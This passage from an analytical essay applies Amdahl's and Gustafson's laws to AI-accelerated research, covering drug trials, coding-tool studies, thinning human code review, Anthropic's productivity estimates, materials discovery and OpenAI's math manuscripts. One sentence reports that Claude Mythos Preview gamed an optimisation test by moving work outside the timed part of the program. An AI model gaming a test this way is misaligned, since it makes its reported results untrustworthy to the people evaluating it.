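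Blekhman avoids the mistake of counting hours by listing only calendar delays, but he doesn't say which of them overlap. A lab can negotiate a data agreement while its mice are breeding, and it can often start a project with existing funds while a new grant application is under review. Adding up every delay on his list would overstate both how long research takes and how much of that time AI can't shorten.

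### One drug, stage by stage

Drug development is the standard example of a limit on speedup, because most of its slow stages must follow one another. Agrawal and colleagues report that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has said that designing one drug takes ten years on average and that AI might reduce this to months or even weeks. The table below uses his ten years as the length of the whole programme. The split into stages is assumed, in round numbers. The first trial phase tests safety in a small group, the second checks for signs of benefit in patients, and the third compares the drug with the alternative in a much larger group. Regulators then review the results.

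| Stage | Years now | Design 100 times faster | Trials in half the time | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design | 3 | 0.03 | 3 | 0.03 |
| Animal tests | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Phase 1 trial | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Phase 2 trial | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Phase 3 trial | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Review | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 10 | 7.03 | 7.5 | 4.53 |
| Speedup | – | 1.42 | 1.33 | 2.21 |

Making design 100 times faster cuts it from three years to 11 days and brings the drug to patients three years earlier. Making it 1,000 times faster would save only another ten days. Halving the length of the trials, a far smaller improvement in itself, saves two and a half years. (Companies can also overlap the phases, which shortens the path without making any single phase faster.)

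Faster design makes shortening the trials more worthwhile. Before design gets faster, halving the trial time shortens the programme by 25 percent. Afterwards, trials take up 71 percent of the remaining time, and halving the trial time shortens the programme by 36 percent.

The result does not depend very much on the assumed split. If design took two of the ten years, a hundredfold speedup would shorten the programme by a factor of 1.25, and if it took five, by a factor of 1.98. The whole programme would still take years in both cases, not the months Hassabis seems to promise. To finish in months, the seven years of testing and review would also have to shrink more than sevenfold. His claim may be reasonable for design alone, which is the word he used.

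The table covers a single successful drug, on the assumption that an AI-designed drug needs the same tests as any other. It does not show how many drugs fail along the way.

### Weak links

Agrawal and colleagues agree that experiments and clinical trials may hold back scientific output for a long time, but their formula does not capture this. It calculates scientific productivity by multiplying four numbers: how well a team finds questions, how well it finds ideas, how likely a tested design is to work, and how many tests a scientist can carry out. If AI raises the chance that a design works from one in a thousand to one in ten, productivity in the formula rises a hundredfold, with no 1/f limit.

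This happens for two reasons. With a better design, the team needs fewer tests for each success, so progress in design also saves time in testing. Agrawal and colleagues also assume that the team always has enough scientists to run the tests it needs, which simplifies the mathematics but removes the bottleneck they warn about in the text.

*Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) models an economy in which every task is essential and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is below one. Total output can't exceed the output of the scarcest task, or weak link, even if everything else is unlimited. The tasks don't have to happen in any particular order, so a weak link can limit output without being serial in the sense of waiting for an earlier result. Charles Jones points out in *AI and Our Economic Future* that people now have 100 million times more transistors on their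 desks than in the 1970s, but they are not 100 million times more productive.

Agrawal and colleagues cite another of his results, that automating all cognitive labour without limit would raise output by only 50 percent. Cognitive labour accounts for about a third of the economy, so f is two-thirds and Amdahl's limit, 1/f, is 1.5.

Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, applies similar reasoning to research budgets. About two-thirds of research spending goes on people and one-third on machines, buildings and materials. Jones asks what would happen if everything in that third became infinitely productive. Amdahl's limit is again 1.5, but he finds that progress would be 2.25 times as fast, because the lab could move that third of its budget to the slow tasks. It would then spend 1.5 times as much on them, and 1.5 × 1.5 is 2.25.

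AI cannot replace a particle accelerator. If it could take over only half of the non-labour tasks, the same calculation would give 1.44.

Whether a lab can collect the extra 1.5 depends on why its slow tasks are slow. It can hire more technicians or pay for time on another telescope. For the mouse study, where the waiting is biological, the extra money buys nothing, and Amdahl's 1.5 is the better guide. (Jones is also calculating progress per dollar, which is not the same as the time a given project takes.)

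Jones bases his choice of formula on a study of hundreds of scientific and technological fields that he did with Mohammad Ahmadpoor. In the median field, the bottlenecks were about as strong as in Amdahl's law. But the study was about how a team's output depends on its members. Assuming that machines and people combine in the same way goes beyond that evidence, although Jones thinks the same principles apply.

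Jones finds that the number of tasks AI can do matters much more than how well it does them. If AI were infinitely good at all the non-labour tasks and also did a quarter of researchers' current work infinitely well, progress could be at most four times as fast. If it did 90 percent of their work, the limit would be 225 times. In Amdahl's law, f falls from 1/2 in the first case to 1/15 in the second, and moving money to the remaining tasks squares the speedup.

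Jones and Tonetti reach a similar conclusion from the history of the American economy. They estimate that if machines had kept improving at the same pace since 1950 but had never taken over any new tasks, 87 percent of the productivity growth up to 2023 would not have happened. Faster machines helped mainly because people kept finding new things for them to do, which in Amdahl's terms means that f kept shrinking. The estimate is shaky because they used ChatGPT to identify which tasks were automated and when, a measurement they themselves call "heroic". The paper is still marked as preliminary.

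Even so, the tasks that remain can hold growth back for a long time. In their model, if AI follows the pattern of past automation, the economy is growing at only 2.5 percent a year by 2075. If the whole economy starts to automate as quickly as the computer industry has, growth explodes, but not until about 2060, when machines take over the last weak links.

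## What has happened where AI sped up one stage of the work

The argument for a limit assumes that when AI speeds up one stage of a project, the other stages keep their old pace. Software development is a good place to check this, because AI has made writing code much faster and developers' tools record the later stages. Programmers save their work in small bundles of changes called commits. When a piece of work is ready, they open a pull request so that colleagues can review the commits and merge them into the shared code. Periodically they package a project as a release, a numbered version that other people can use. Programming takes up much of the time in AI research, as Owen's interviewees said, so figures from software development are direct evidence about that field but only an analogy for biology or physics.

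### From lines of code to releases

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (2026), Demirer, Musolff and Yang studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a code-sharing website. They combined the public record of each developer's work with Microsoft's data on who used which AI tools between 2022 and 2026. The tools came in three generations: autocomplete, which suggests code as the developer types; sync agents, which edit files and run tests while the developer watches; and async agents, which work on a task alone and return a finished pull request.

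Developers may adopt a new tool when they are already busier than usual. Demirer and colleagues therefore matched each adopter with a developer from a year earlier, when fewer people used AI, who had been about as active over the preceding twelve weeks. As a check, they ran the same comparison on coding tools that don't use AI. They estimated that autocomplete increased commits by 36 percent, compared with 26 percent in earlier field experiments, so their method may overstate the gains a little.

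Their combined estimates for a developer who adopts all three generations are:

| What they counted | After adoption, relative to before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

The gain shrinks at every step, most sharply between lines and files. It drops sharply again between pull requests and projects, from 2.5 to 1.5. According to Demirer and colleagues, this second drop comes where the tools stop helping. Agents can write code and open pull requests, but people still decide which projects to work on and when to release them.

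Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a weak-link model like Jones and Tonetti's, applied to the stages of a single production process. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the output of one stage and human effort at the next, so extra code is a poor replacement for review. In the model, if 1 percent more code initially raises the next stage's output by half a percent, unlimited code would raise it by only 26 percent.

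Amdahl's law predicts a larger gain, because making half of a job instantaneous doubles the speed. The two results differ because the model holds human effort at later stages fixed, while Amdahl's formula assumes that a worker who finishes the code early goes straight on to the next task. Demirer and colleagues say fixing the effort is a significant simplification, since real developers do reallocate their time.

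Demirer and colleagues also looked at what happened after release in four software marketplaces, including Apple's App Store and the Google Play Store. The number of new apps has risen since mid-2025, sharply in some of the marketplaces and hardly at all in one. But total use of new apps in the first three months after launch did not rise in any of the four. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need longer to find them, and the researchers could not tell which.

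### Working backwards to the unaccelerated share

If S is the speedup of the whole job, anyone who knows S and N can solve Amdahl's formula for f:

f = (N/S − 1) / (N − 1)

The Karp–Flatt metric is an estimate, based on measured speedup, of f, the fraction of the work that was not sped up. Programmers use it to find out why a parallel program runs slower than they hoped. If coding became 2.8 times faster and the whole process 1.3 times faster, f is (2.8/1.3 − 1)/1.8, or about 0.64. AI would then leave 64 percent of the work as slow as before, and releases could never come more than 1.56 times as fast, however fast coding became.

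This calculation assumes that both figures describe the same people, which is roughly true here because they come from the same study and the same method of comparison. But the 2.8 and the 1.3 combine separate estimates for three generations of tools, so no single group of developers necessarily had both gains. For sync agents alone, Demirer and colleagues found 65 percent more pull requests and 20 percent more releases, which gives an f of 0.58.

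The value of f also depends on which stage is treated as the accelerated one. In the table above, f is 0.76 for lines of code and 0.62 for pull requests. It is more sensitive to small errors in S. If the true gain in releases were 1.5 instead of 1.3, f would be 0.48, and if it were 1.1, f would be 0.86.

A more serious problem is that Amdahl's law assumes a fixed job, but the job has changed. There are now more than twice as many commits per release as before.

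The 2.8 is also a count of commits. The formula needs to know how many times faster a developer writes one commit, and the two are equal only if developers spend as many hours on coding as they used to. They probably don't. Suppose that developers work the same total hours as before, and that each release still takes the same amount of work other than coding. Then 30 percent more releases take 30 percent more of that other work, which leaves less time for code. The same two counts are then compatible with very different values of f:

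| Share of time on other work before AI (f) | Share of time on other work now | How many times faster coding must have become |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 33% | 3.1 |
| 50% | 65% | 4.0 |
| 64% | 83% | 6.0 |
| 75% | 98% | 28 |

The counts are consistent with any unaccelerated share f below about 77 percent, so they only set an upper limit on it. Even if coding used to be three-quarters of the job, the figures could be explained by developers choosing to write more code for each release. Testing that explanation would require records of how developers spent their hours before and after coding sped up.

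Overlapping stages cause a different error, as in the mouse example. If an agent writes the next feature while the developer reviews a colleague's work, the coding may not be on the critical path, and the formula gives a high f even if people spent most of their hours coding. Changes in what each release or commit contains can also distort the measured gain. If releases now contain more features, the gain in releases understates the progress. If AI splits the same work into more commits, the gain in commits overstates it.

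The releases figure is an especially crude measure of the whole. Demirer and colleagues describe their outcome as a yes-or-no indicator of release, so it doesn't reflect additional releases in the same period or the quality of a release. The 0.64 is therefore best read as an illustration of the method.

### A company that doubled its pull requests

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) looks more closely at what happens downstream, though only at one firm. In June 2025 the technology chief of a medium-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer per month. The company gave the researchers its records from January 2024 to April 2026, which cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests. By the end of that period, the average active developer was opening 44.3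 pull requests a month, 2.09 times the early 2025 figure of 21.2.

AI probably caused only part of the increase. The study by He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after they started using AI with the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same. Output rose by about 12 percent at first and kept growing as developers used the tools more. The main estimate is a gain of 1.46 times by April 2026. The size of the gain is uncertain because developers chose when to start and the whole company was speeding up at the same time. Averaged over all the months since adoption, the gain is 42 percent by one method and 14 percent by another.

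The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, so developers do not seem to have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. But He and colleagues had no records of which features or fixes reached customers, so they can't say what the extra code achieved. The company was also unusually well placed to benefit from the tools, because it paid for unlimited use and had many new projects. The researchers treat their estimates as an upper bound for the industry.

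The total number of pull requests rose 3.1 times, while the number of people reviewing them rose only 1.5 times, so each reviewer's load doubled. The company coped mostly by changing what review involved:

| Share of pull requests that received | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

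The share of pull requests with a written human comment fell from 39 to 21 percent while the total grew to 3.1 times its earlier size, so reviewers were commenting on about 1.7 times as many as before. At the old share, that much reviewing would have supported only roughly 1.7 times as many pull requests in total. The rest of the increase depended on letting more code through with a silent approval or no human review.

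Whether that counts as progress depends on whether the AI reviewers catch as many faults as people did. If they do, the company has shrunk its unaccelerated share of the work. If they catch fewer, some of the time saved comes from checking less thoroughly. He and colleagues found no sign of trouble in how often developers reversed a change, or in how many bug fixes they opened in the two weeks after an AI-written pull request. That is decent evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but not much evidence about faults that take months to surface or how well anyone still understands the code.

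After the mandate, pull requests the company labelled as AI-written took 22 percent longer from first commit to merge than others of the same size by the same author in the same month. Nearly all the extra time came after the author opened the pull request, and most of it came after a reviewer first responded. The measurement excludes any time AI saved before the first commit, and the AI-written work may have been harder in ways the researchers couldn't measure.

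The same thing happened across the company. The slowest tenth of pull requests that received a written human comment used to take more than about 63 hours. That threshold peaked near 114 hours and was still about 73 hours in 2026.

Amdahl's formula cannot produce this result, because in the formula speeding up one stage never makes a job take longer. The formula leaves out the queue that can form when many jobs share a reviewer. Faster writing sends the reviewer more jobs, and each one may wait longer. The company roughly doubled its throughput per developer, but carefully reviewed changes took longer. Similarly, the owner of the 100 processors could finish more jobs per hour by letting each one take longer.

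Human review is thinning elsewhere too. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects, with between 54,000 and 162,000 merged pull requests per quarter since early 2024. By the end of the period, 17 percent of them carried traces of AI use. People typically reviewed these less often than the rest, by a median of 8.1 percentage points. That gap disappears when the figures are weighted by contributor, so a few very prolific accounts probably explain it. Reviewers also wrote fewer comments per thousand lines on code with no trace of AI, which suggests that they are spreading their attention more thinly over everything. (Some of that code may have come from AI without leaving a trace.)

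### Anthropic's estimates of its own speedup

In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that the company was merging eight times as much code per engineer per day as in 2024. It acknowledged that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, since lines of code measure quantity and not quality. In a March 2026 poll of 130 people on Anthropic's research teams, also reported there, the median respondent thought they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview, then the company's newest model, as they would have with no AI. The question was about the kinds of projects they would have worked on regardless, so the answers estimate something close to Amdahl's figure, the gain on the old mix of work. Anthropic expects the true number was somewhat lower, partly because METR has found that developers overestimate how much AI helps them.

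Putting the 8 and the 4 into the formula gives an f of 0.14, but this estimate is unreliable. The 8 is a count of code and covers engineers across the company, while the 4 is an opinion about output and covers research staff. The two numbers also come from different months.

As Claude produced more code at Anthropic, human review became the new bottleneck, which the company calls "one signature" of Amdahl's law. In response, Anthropic now has Claude read every proposed change before it merges. In a retrospective test, this automated reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, the company's public chatbot site. Anthropic also ran into a bottleneck outside engineering, because its staff now generate far more ideas, tools and initiatives than the company can pursue.

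The more important measure for AI research is how much faster the whole company makes progress. A few months earlier, in the system card for Mythos Preview (the document in which a company reports a model's abilities and risks), Anthropic had tried to convert the fourfold figure into an AI R&D progress multiplier and got less than two. Researchers who work faster still need computing power to test promising ideas at scale, and extra research effort has diminishing returns. Anthropic estimated that doubling the rate of progress this way would take about ten times the uplift its staff reported, or around fortyfold.

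The system card does not give the formula, but two simple ones fit the claim that a fortyfold uplift doubles progress. Amdahl's law fits with an f of 0.49, which gives 1.6 times the progress for a fourfold uplift and a ceiling just above two, however large the uplift. The other formula raises the uplift to a fixed power, as economists often do with elasticities. A power of about 0.19 fits, which gives only 1.3 times the progress for a fourfold uplift but has no ceiling. Both results for a fourfold uplift are below two, as Anthropic said, but the formulas predict different gains as the models improve.

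*If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, disputes both halves of the calculation. A fourfold "uplift" might mean that everyone at the company works four times faster at everything, including meetings and thinking; that the company has four times as many staff, which is worth much less; or only that last week's work would have taken four times as long without AI. Under the first and most demanding definition, Redwood guesses, with low confidence, that Anthropic's real gain was about 1.55x.

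Redwood also thinks that a genuine fourfold gain would do far more than Anthropic assumed. Its formula has two steps:

Algorithmic progress = labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45

AI progress = 2/3 × algorithmic progress + 1/3

With four times the labour and no extra computing power for experiments, algorithmic progress goes about 2.15 times faster. Redwood attributes two-thirds of AI progress to algorithms and the rest to larger training runs, which faster researchers don't speed up, so overall AI progress goes about 1.75 times faster. Doubling it would take about 5.3 times the labour, far less than 40 times.

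Redwood takes a geometric mean of labour and computing power, and then an arithmetic mean of the result and the training runs. Amdahl's law would use a harmonic mean both times (all three means are discussed in the earlier section). If Redwood's weights are treated as shares of time, that gives 1.4 instead of 1.75. Redwood is also unsure of the exponents and finds anything from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible for labour, which gives answers from about 1.3 to 2.1. The disagreement with Anthropic is therefore mostly about how well extra research labour can make up for a lack of computing power, and the survey can't settle that.

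Anthropic has other reasons to doubt that AI has already doubled its pace. On its index of test scores, its models improved 1.86 to 4.3 times as fast in the period leading up to Mythos Preview as they had before, depending on where the trend is split. But Anthropic interviewed the people responsible and concluded that human research had produced the gains it could identify. It also followed up early claims that the model had made major research contributions on its own, and found that the contributions were real but smaller than first thought. In July 2026 it judged that a later model, Claude Opus 5, was still not close to replacing its researchers and did not meet its threshold for "dramatic AI-attributable acceleration", which is roughly two years of progress in one.

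These judgments deserve some weight because Anthropic is well placed to see its own work, but outsiders can check very little of them. The company says it can't publish details of the human advances behind the faster improvement, and that it gave external reviewers more information.

### Why the 52-fold test does not fit the formula

Anthropic gives each new Claude model a program that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the program run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 made the program about 3 times faster on average in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled human researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.

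In Amdahl's law, N is how many times faster someone completes a stage of the work. Here that would be the time a person takes to reach a result divided by the time Claude takes to reach the same one, which Anthropic has not reported. The 52 is how many times faster the program runs afterwards, so it can't be used as N to calculate how much faster research goes.

Dividing 52 by 4 does not help either, because some increases in speed take much more work than others. In a different optimisation test in the Mythos Preview system card, Anthropic estimates that a person needs an hour to make the code 4 times faster, 8 hours to make it 200 times faster and 40 hours to make it 300 times faster.

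The result also depends on how slow the original code was. Anthropic warns that the 52-fold speedup does not apply to real training, where engineers have usually already removed the obvious waste. In some attempts, Mythos Preview gamed the test by moving nearly all the work into a part of the program that the timer didn't cover. Anthropic left those attempts out of the score. The remaining results are good evidence that Claude has become much better at this kind of task, and Anthropic uses them only to show that.

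### When people change what they work on

All these inferences can also understate the gain, because people with a new tool do more of what it does well. At the company that He and colleagues studied, adopting AI was associated with 44 percent more pull requests in code repositories created since 2022, compared with a statistically uncertain 12 percent more in older ones. Managers, who had written little code before, increased their output by 86 percent, far more than any group of engineers. Anthropic's staff also had Claude do work that they would otherwise have left undone, including a backlog of about 800 fixes.

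The formula with the elasticity of substitution gives an estimate of how much changing the mix of work might add, using the f of 0.64 and the coding speed of 2.8 despite their faults. The overall gain is a factor of 1.30 with fixed proportions and 1.33 at Demirer and colleagues' elasticity of 0.25, so changing the mix adds almost nothing at that elasticity. The gain rises to 1.45 at an elasticity of one and 1.65 at two.

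An elasticity of 0.25 may be too low for research, where a team can often choose a different question if a slow stage holds up its first choice. It is also an average for how people wrote software between 2022 and 2026, and some of the slow adjustment may reflect habits that organisations will change. He and colleagues saw the gain grow for at least nine months after a developer started using AI.

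But counting the new work at full value would also be a mistake. The extra apps found few users in total. He and colleagues counted only work in the code repositories, so the 86 percent does not reflect any meetings or mentoring that managers gave up to write code.

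## Doing more research at once

The argument for a limit assumes that a team wants to finish a given project sooner. Gustafson's engineers instead waited just as long and solved a bigger problem. By the same reasoning, if AI greatly increases how much thinking researchers can do, they will ask more and larger questions in the same number of years, so the relevant measure is throughput.

AI barely shortened the ageing-mouse project, but it cut the team's working hours by almost 80 percent, so the same people can now staff nearly five such studies at once. Each study still takes 26 months, but the team finishes 4.8 times as many per year.

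The team would also need five times as many mice and cages, and five drugs worth testing. If the second study could only be designed after the first had reported, running them together would be impossible. So Gustafson's reply holds for research only if:

1. there are enough questions worth asking;
2. most of them can start without waiting for answers to the others;
3. the other things research needs, such as laboratory space, money and colleagues' attention, grow too.

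Sandia's machine met the third condition automatically, because every extra processor came with its own memory, but a subscription to an AI model does not give a lab more physical facilities, such as rooms for housing mice.

### A century of biology in ten years

Amodei (2024), in *Machines of Loving Grace*, makes the fullest case that biology could meet these conditions. The AI he has in mind is not a tool for analysing data. It would do nearly everything a biologist does, including designing experiments and directing robots or people to carry them out. His forecast of 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years rests on a chain of steps, and the two laws come in at different points:

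| Step | Reasoning |
|---|---|
| About one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique, drives more than half of progress in biology | Neither law |
| With many more talented researchers, such discoveries would come at least ten times as often | Neither law |
| Many of them, perhaps most, are independent, so researchers can pursue them in parallel | Gustafson |
| Experiments take a certain time, and researchers must repeat them a certain number of times | Amdahl |
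| A century of progress could fit into ten years, but not into one | Both |

He offers three pieces of evidence for the second step. A tiny number of researchers make these discoveries, often repeatedly, which suggests skill rather than luck. Many discoveries could have come years earlier. For example, biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that it could edit genes. And successful projects were often small and poorly funded. The repeat discoveries are weaker evidence of skill than they seem, because someone who has made one famous discovery gets more money and better colleagues for the next.

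Ten times as much research at once could produce more discoveries without making the first ones arrive sooner. Suppose every discovery needs three rounds of experiments, one after another, and each round takes eight months. Nothing arrives in the first two years, however many researchers are at work, but a hundred independent discoveries could then arrive together. Amdahl's law describes the minimum wait, while Gustafson's law describes how much more can be done in the same time. This is why Amodei is open to the idea of 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, which he admits may sound absurd, but is very sceptical about 100 years of progress in one year.

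The forecast therefore depends heavily on discoveries being independent, and for that he relies mostly on his experience as a biologist. Suppose that 100 major discoveries, a century's worth at the present rate, each take two years with AI. If 90 are independent and the other ten form a single chain, in which each needs the one before, 92 arrive within five years and 95 within ten. If the same hundred form ten chains of ten, only 20 arrive within five years and 50 within ten. The forecast can therefore hold if a field has a few long chains, but not if it consists entirely of them.

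But Amodei also says that everything else in biology and medicine mostly follows from the major discoveries, and he quotes the biologist Sydney Brenner, who thought that progress depends on new techniques, new discoveries and new ideas, "probably in that order". So although the major discoveries may be independent of one another, most other work in the field depends on them.

His tenfold figure requires the follow-up work, including trials in patients, to speed up as much as the major discoveries. If those discoveries drive half of progress and only they come ten times as fast, biology as a whole advances 5.5 times as fast if the two halves add up, and 1.8 times as fast if progress requires both in fixed proportions. He thinks a drug that works very well could get through trials in about a year, and that a few tries would be enough. If he is right, the follow-up work fits into the window.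 If each drug still takes about seven years of testing and review, as in the earlier example, very little of it does.

### The laboratory as the scarce resource

McCarty (2024), in *Levers for Biological Progress*, replied within weeks for Asimov Press, which he helped to found. He shares the ambition but doubts that laboratory work can keep up. He argues that many of biology's bottlenecks today are "biophysical, rather than computational". Nearly every experiment in molecular biology requires copying a piece of DNA and putting it into cells, which takes up to a week. Human cells divide about once a day. The only way to find out whether a plant gene will produce a working protein in a bacterium is to try it. He thinks the speed of experiments is probably the greatest bottleneck, because it limits how many ideas biologists can test.

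He also gives an example of a discovery that had to wait for a method. A few years ago a researcher found RNA molecules tagged with sugars, which seem to matter for signalling between cells. The standard methods of studying RNA filtered these molecules out, so nobody had seen them before. A thousand clever people reading the existing data would not have found them, although one might have thought to question the filtering.

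Some of the obstacles on McCarty's list are delays and others are costs. Delays, such as the time cells take to grow, make experiments take longer, while costs limit how many can be run. Making one letter of DNA to order cost about $20 in 2000 and about $0.10 in 2024, though the price stopped falling in 2020. The DNA for a protein of 1,000 amino acids has 3,000 letters, so it costs about $300. If AI makes designing 10,000 proteins as easy as designing ten, a lab that tests every design will spend $3 million on DNA instead of $3,000.

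Sun and Ni's formula gives the resulting gain if laboratory capacity takes the place of memory. Suppose a project takes 12 months, six for experiments and six for thinking, and AI does the thinking 100 times faster. If the lab has G times its previous capacity, it can run the experiments for G projects at once in the same six months.

| Laboratory capacity (G) | Months until all the projects are done | Speedup from the formula | Projects per year, compared with before |
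|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.1 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 6.1 | 2.9 | 3.9 |
| 10 | 6.6 | 10 | 18 |
| 100 | 12 | 50.5 | 100 |

The last two columns differ because the formula counts the experiments only once. A lab that runs ten projects does ten sets of experiments, so the last column better measures what the lab achieves.

If the lab doesn't grow, output can at most double, however fast the thinking gets. With ten times the lab capacity, making the AI think ten times faster still would raise output from 18 to 20 times the old rate. Doubling the lab's capacity instead would raise it to 33 times. Past a certain point, spending on cages and DNA pays for more research than spending on AI.

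The two essays disagree less about where the bottlenecks are than about whether laboratories can grow like that. Amodei expects AI to find ways around the bottlenecks over time, for instance by developing methods that replace work on live animals. McCarty thinks faster and cheaper experiments have to come first, partly because they would produce the data that a more capable AI needs. He reports some encouraging targets, such as one research group's hope of mapping all the connections in a mouse's brain for under $100 million, compared with an estimate of $10 billion. But he also passes on a warning from Sam Rodriques, who runs the research organisation FutureHouse. One project in Rodriques's lab kept failing because a chemical from a rubber gasket was getting into the cells' dishes, and a robot running a hundred copies of the experiment would have repeated the failure. It took six months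 to find the cause.

### Crystals on paper

In materials science, AI can already predict new materials far faster than laboratories can make them. GNoME, a Google DeepMind system, predicts which arrangements of atoms would form stable crystals. *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery* (Merchant et al., 2023) reported 2.2 million new structures and picked out about 381,000 as the most stable. Other laboratories had already made 736 of these independently, which is good evidence that the predictions can be right, but those 736 are only about 0.2 percent of the list.

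The obvious remedy is to automate the laboratory too. Szymanski and colleagues (2023) published a paper at the same time on the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley. They reported that it tried to make 58 predicted compounds in 17 days and succeeded with 41. At that pace, one such lab would need about 300 years to attempt 381,000 crystals, and a hundred labs would need about three. G in the table would have to rise a hundredfold to clear the list in a reasonable time.

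The successes are also in dispute. Leeman and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, re-examined the A-Lab's X-ray data and concluded that the lab had made no new materials. The predictions gave each element its own places in the crystal, but in real materials different elements often share places, and the compound then turns out to be a known one. They found this error in two-thirds of the claimed successes. They also thought software could not yet be trusted to interpret such X-ray patterns by itself.

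If they are right, the A-Lab produced no new materials in those 17 days, although its throughput of samples was impressive. The prediction stage has a related problem. Two chemists, Cheetham and Seshadri (2024), looked through GNoME's list of 381,000 candidates and found little evidence of compounds that were new, credible and useful all at once, so the length of the list overstates how many are worth a chemist's time.

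### Seven hundred proofs

Gustafson's reply should work best in mathematics, which needs no physical experiments. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts written largely by an unreleased model. They fall into 372 families, and Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* explains that one family can contain a main result, its consequences and alternative proofs, so 372 is a better count of the results. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, and most of the results took about three hours each of computing on the scale of ChatGPT Pro.

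The work was almost perfectly parallel. OpenAI told Scientific American that nearly every paper came from one prompt to one AI agent, according to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. If computing time matches clock time, producing the 372 results would take about 46 days one after another or an afternoon all at once, not counting failed attempts. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, thinks people should treat the single-prompt claim as unverified until others can use the model and repeat the results.

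A day after publication, OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts because of one sign error. The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript, and the other two used a construction that depended on that argument, so the manuscripts were not all independent (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). The other 719 remained in the collection, and OpenAI revised fourteen of them.

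By 29 November there were still three withdrawals, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). About 42 percent of the main results had a version in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. Sutherland expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but he also expects errors in some proofs, possibly serious ones. Three withdrawals are weak evidence of a low error rate because experts have yet to work through most of the papers.

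The release also bears on whether there are enough questions worth asking. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in his own field, number theory, and found seven of them relevant. Only one of the seven had a Lean proof. This is one person's judgment in one field. Some of the questions were so specific that other mathematicians doubted anyone at OpenAI would have thought of them, and suspected that the model had posed them itself. A model that sets its own problems will never run out of them, so the number it solves is a poor guide to how many problems people wanted solved. Sutherland wants OpenAI to also publish the thousands of problems that the model failed to solve, which would help show whether it solved the problems mathematicians cared about or just the easy ones.

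The number theorist Dongryul Kim said that OpenAI's proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, had removed several technical difficulties from his work, according to 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), which relays the Financial Times. He also said he doesn't know whether anyone understands the proof yet. If the proof is wrong, whatever he builds on it fails too, as with the two dependent manuscripts.

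Another OpenAI result, announced on 26 October, bears on whether more minds can solve a single long problem faster. The company's model proved that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, has a sound mathematical basis. The proof builds on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. Edward Witten, a physicist who helped write the official statement of the problem, told Mint that with "ten Balabans" mathematicians would have finished the job by the 1990s (*AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*).

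If Witten is right, the delay of some thirty years came from a shortage of people who could do the work, not from steps that had to be done in order. Amodei believes such shortages are common in biology. But Witten thinks the second half of the problem, which concerns the masses of the theory's particles, is probably a long way off, because there is no earlier work like Balaban's to start from. Extra minds helped with the first half, which had that starting point, but the second may still have to wait for an idea.

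### Eight hundred fixes

Anthropic's fixes are a smaller case with a clearer benefit. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 changes that cut one class of errors in the company's API, which other programs use to access its models, by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. That is about four fixes a week, which is plausible for someone repairing unfamiliar code, but the estimate is one engineer's guess.

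This is a bigger job in Gustafson's sense, because Anthropic counts it among the work that wouldn't have happened otherwise. Most bugs can be fixed in any order, so the job splits up easily, and the supply of bugs won't run out soon. But the four years probably overstate what Anthropic gained, as time savings on Cadillac tasks tend to, because it could have assigned an engineer to the errors and had chosen not to.

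Unlike many of the crystals and proofs, the 800 fixes have proved useful. Customers run into fewer errors, whether or not anyone understands or admires the changes.

### More papers, less progress?

In most science, a finding helps only if other researchers notice it and build on it. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, argued in *Could AI slow science?* (2025) that this step is already the bottleneck. The number of papers published each year grew 500-fold between 1900 and 2015, while progress, by the measures they could find, stayed constant or slowed. They compare the push for more output to adding lanes to a highway when a toll booth is causing the jam.

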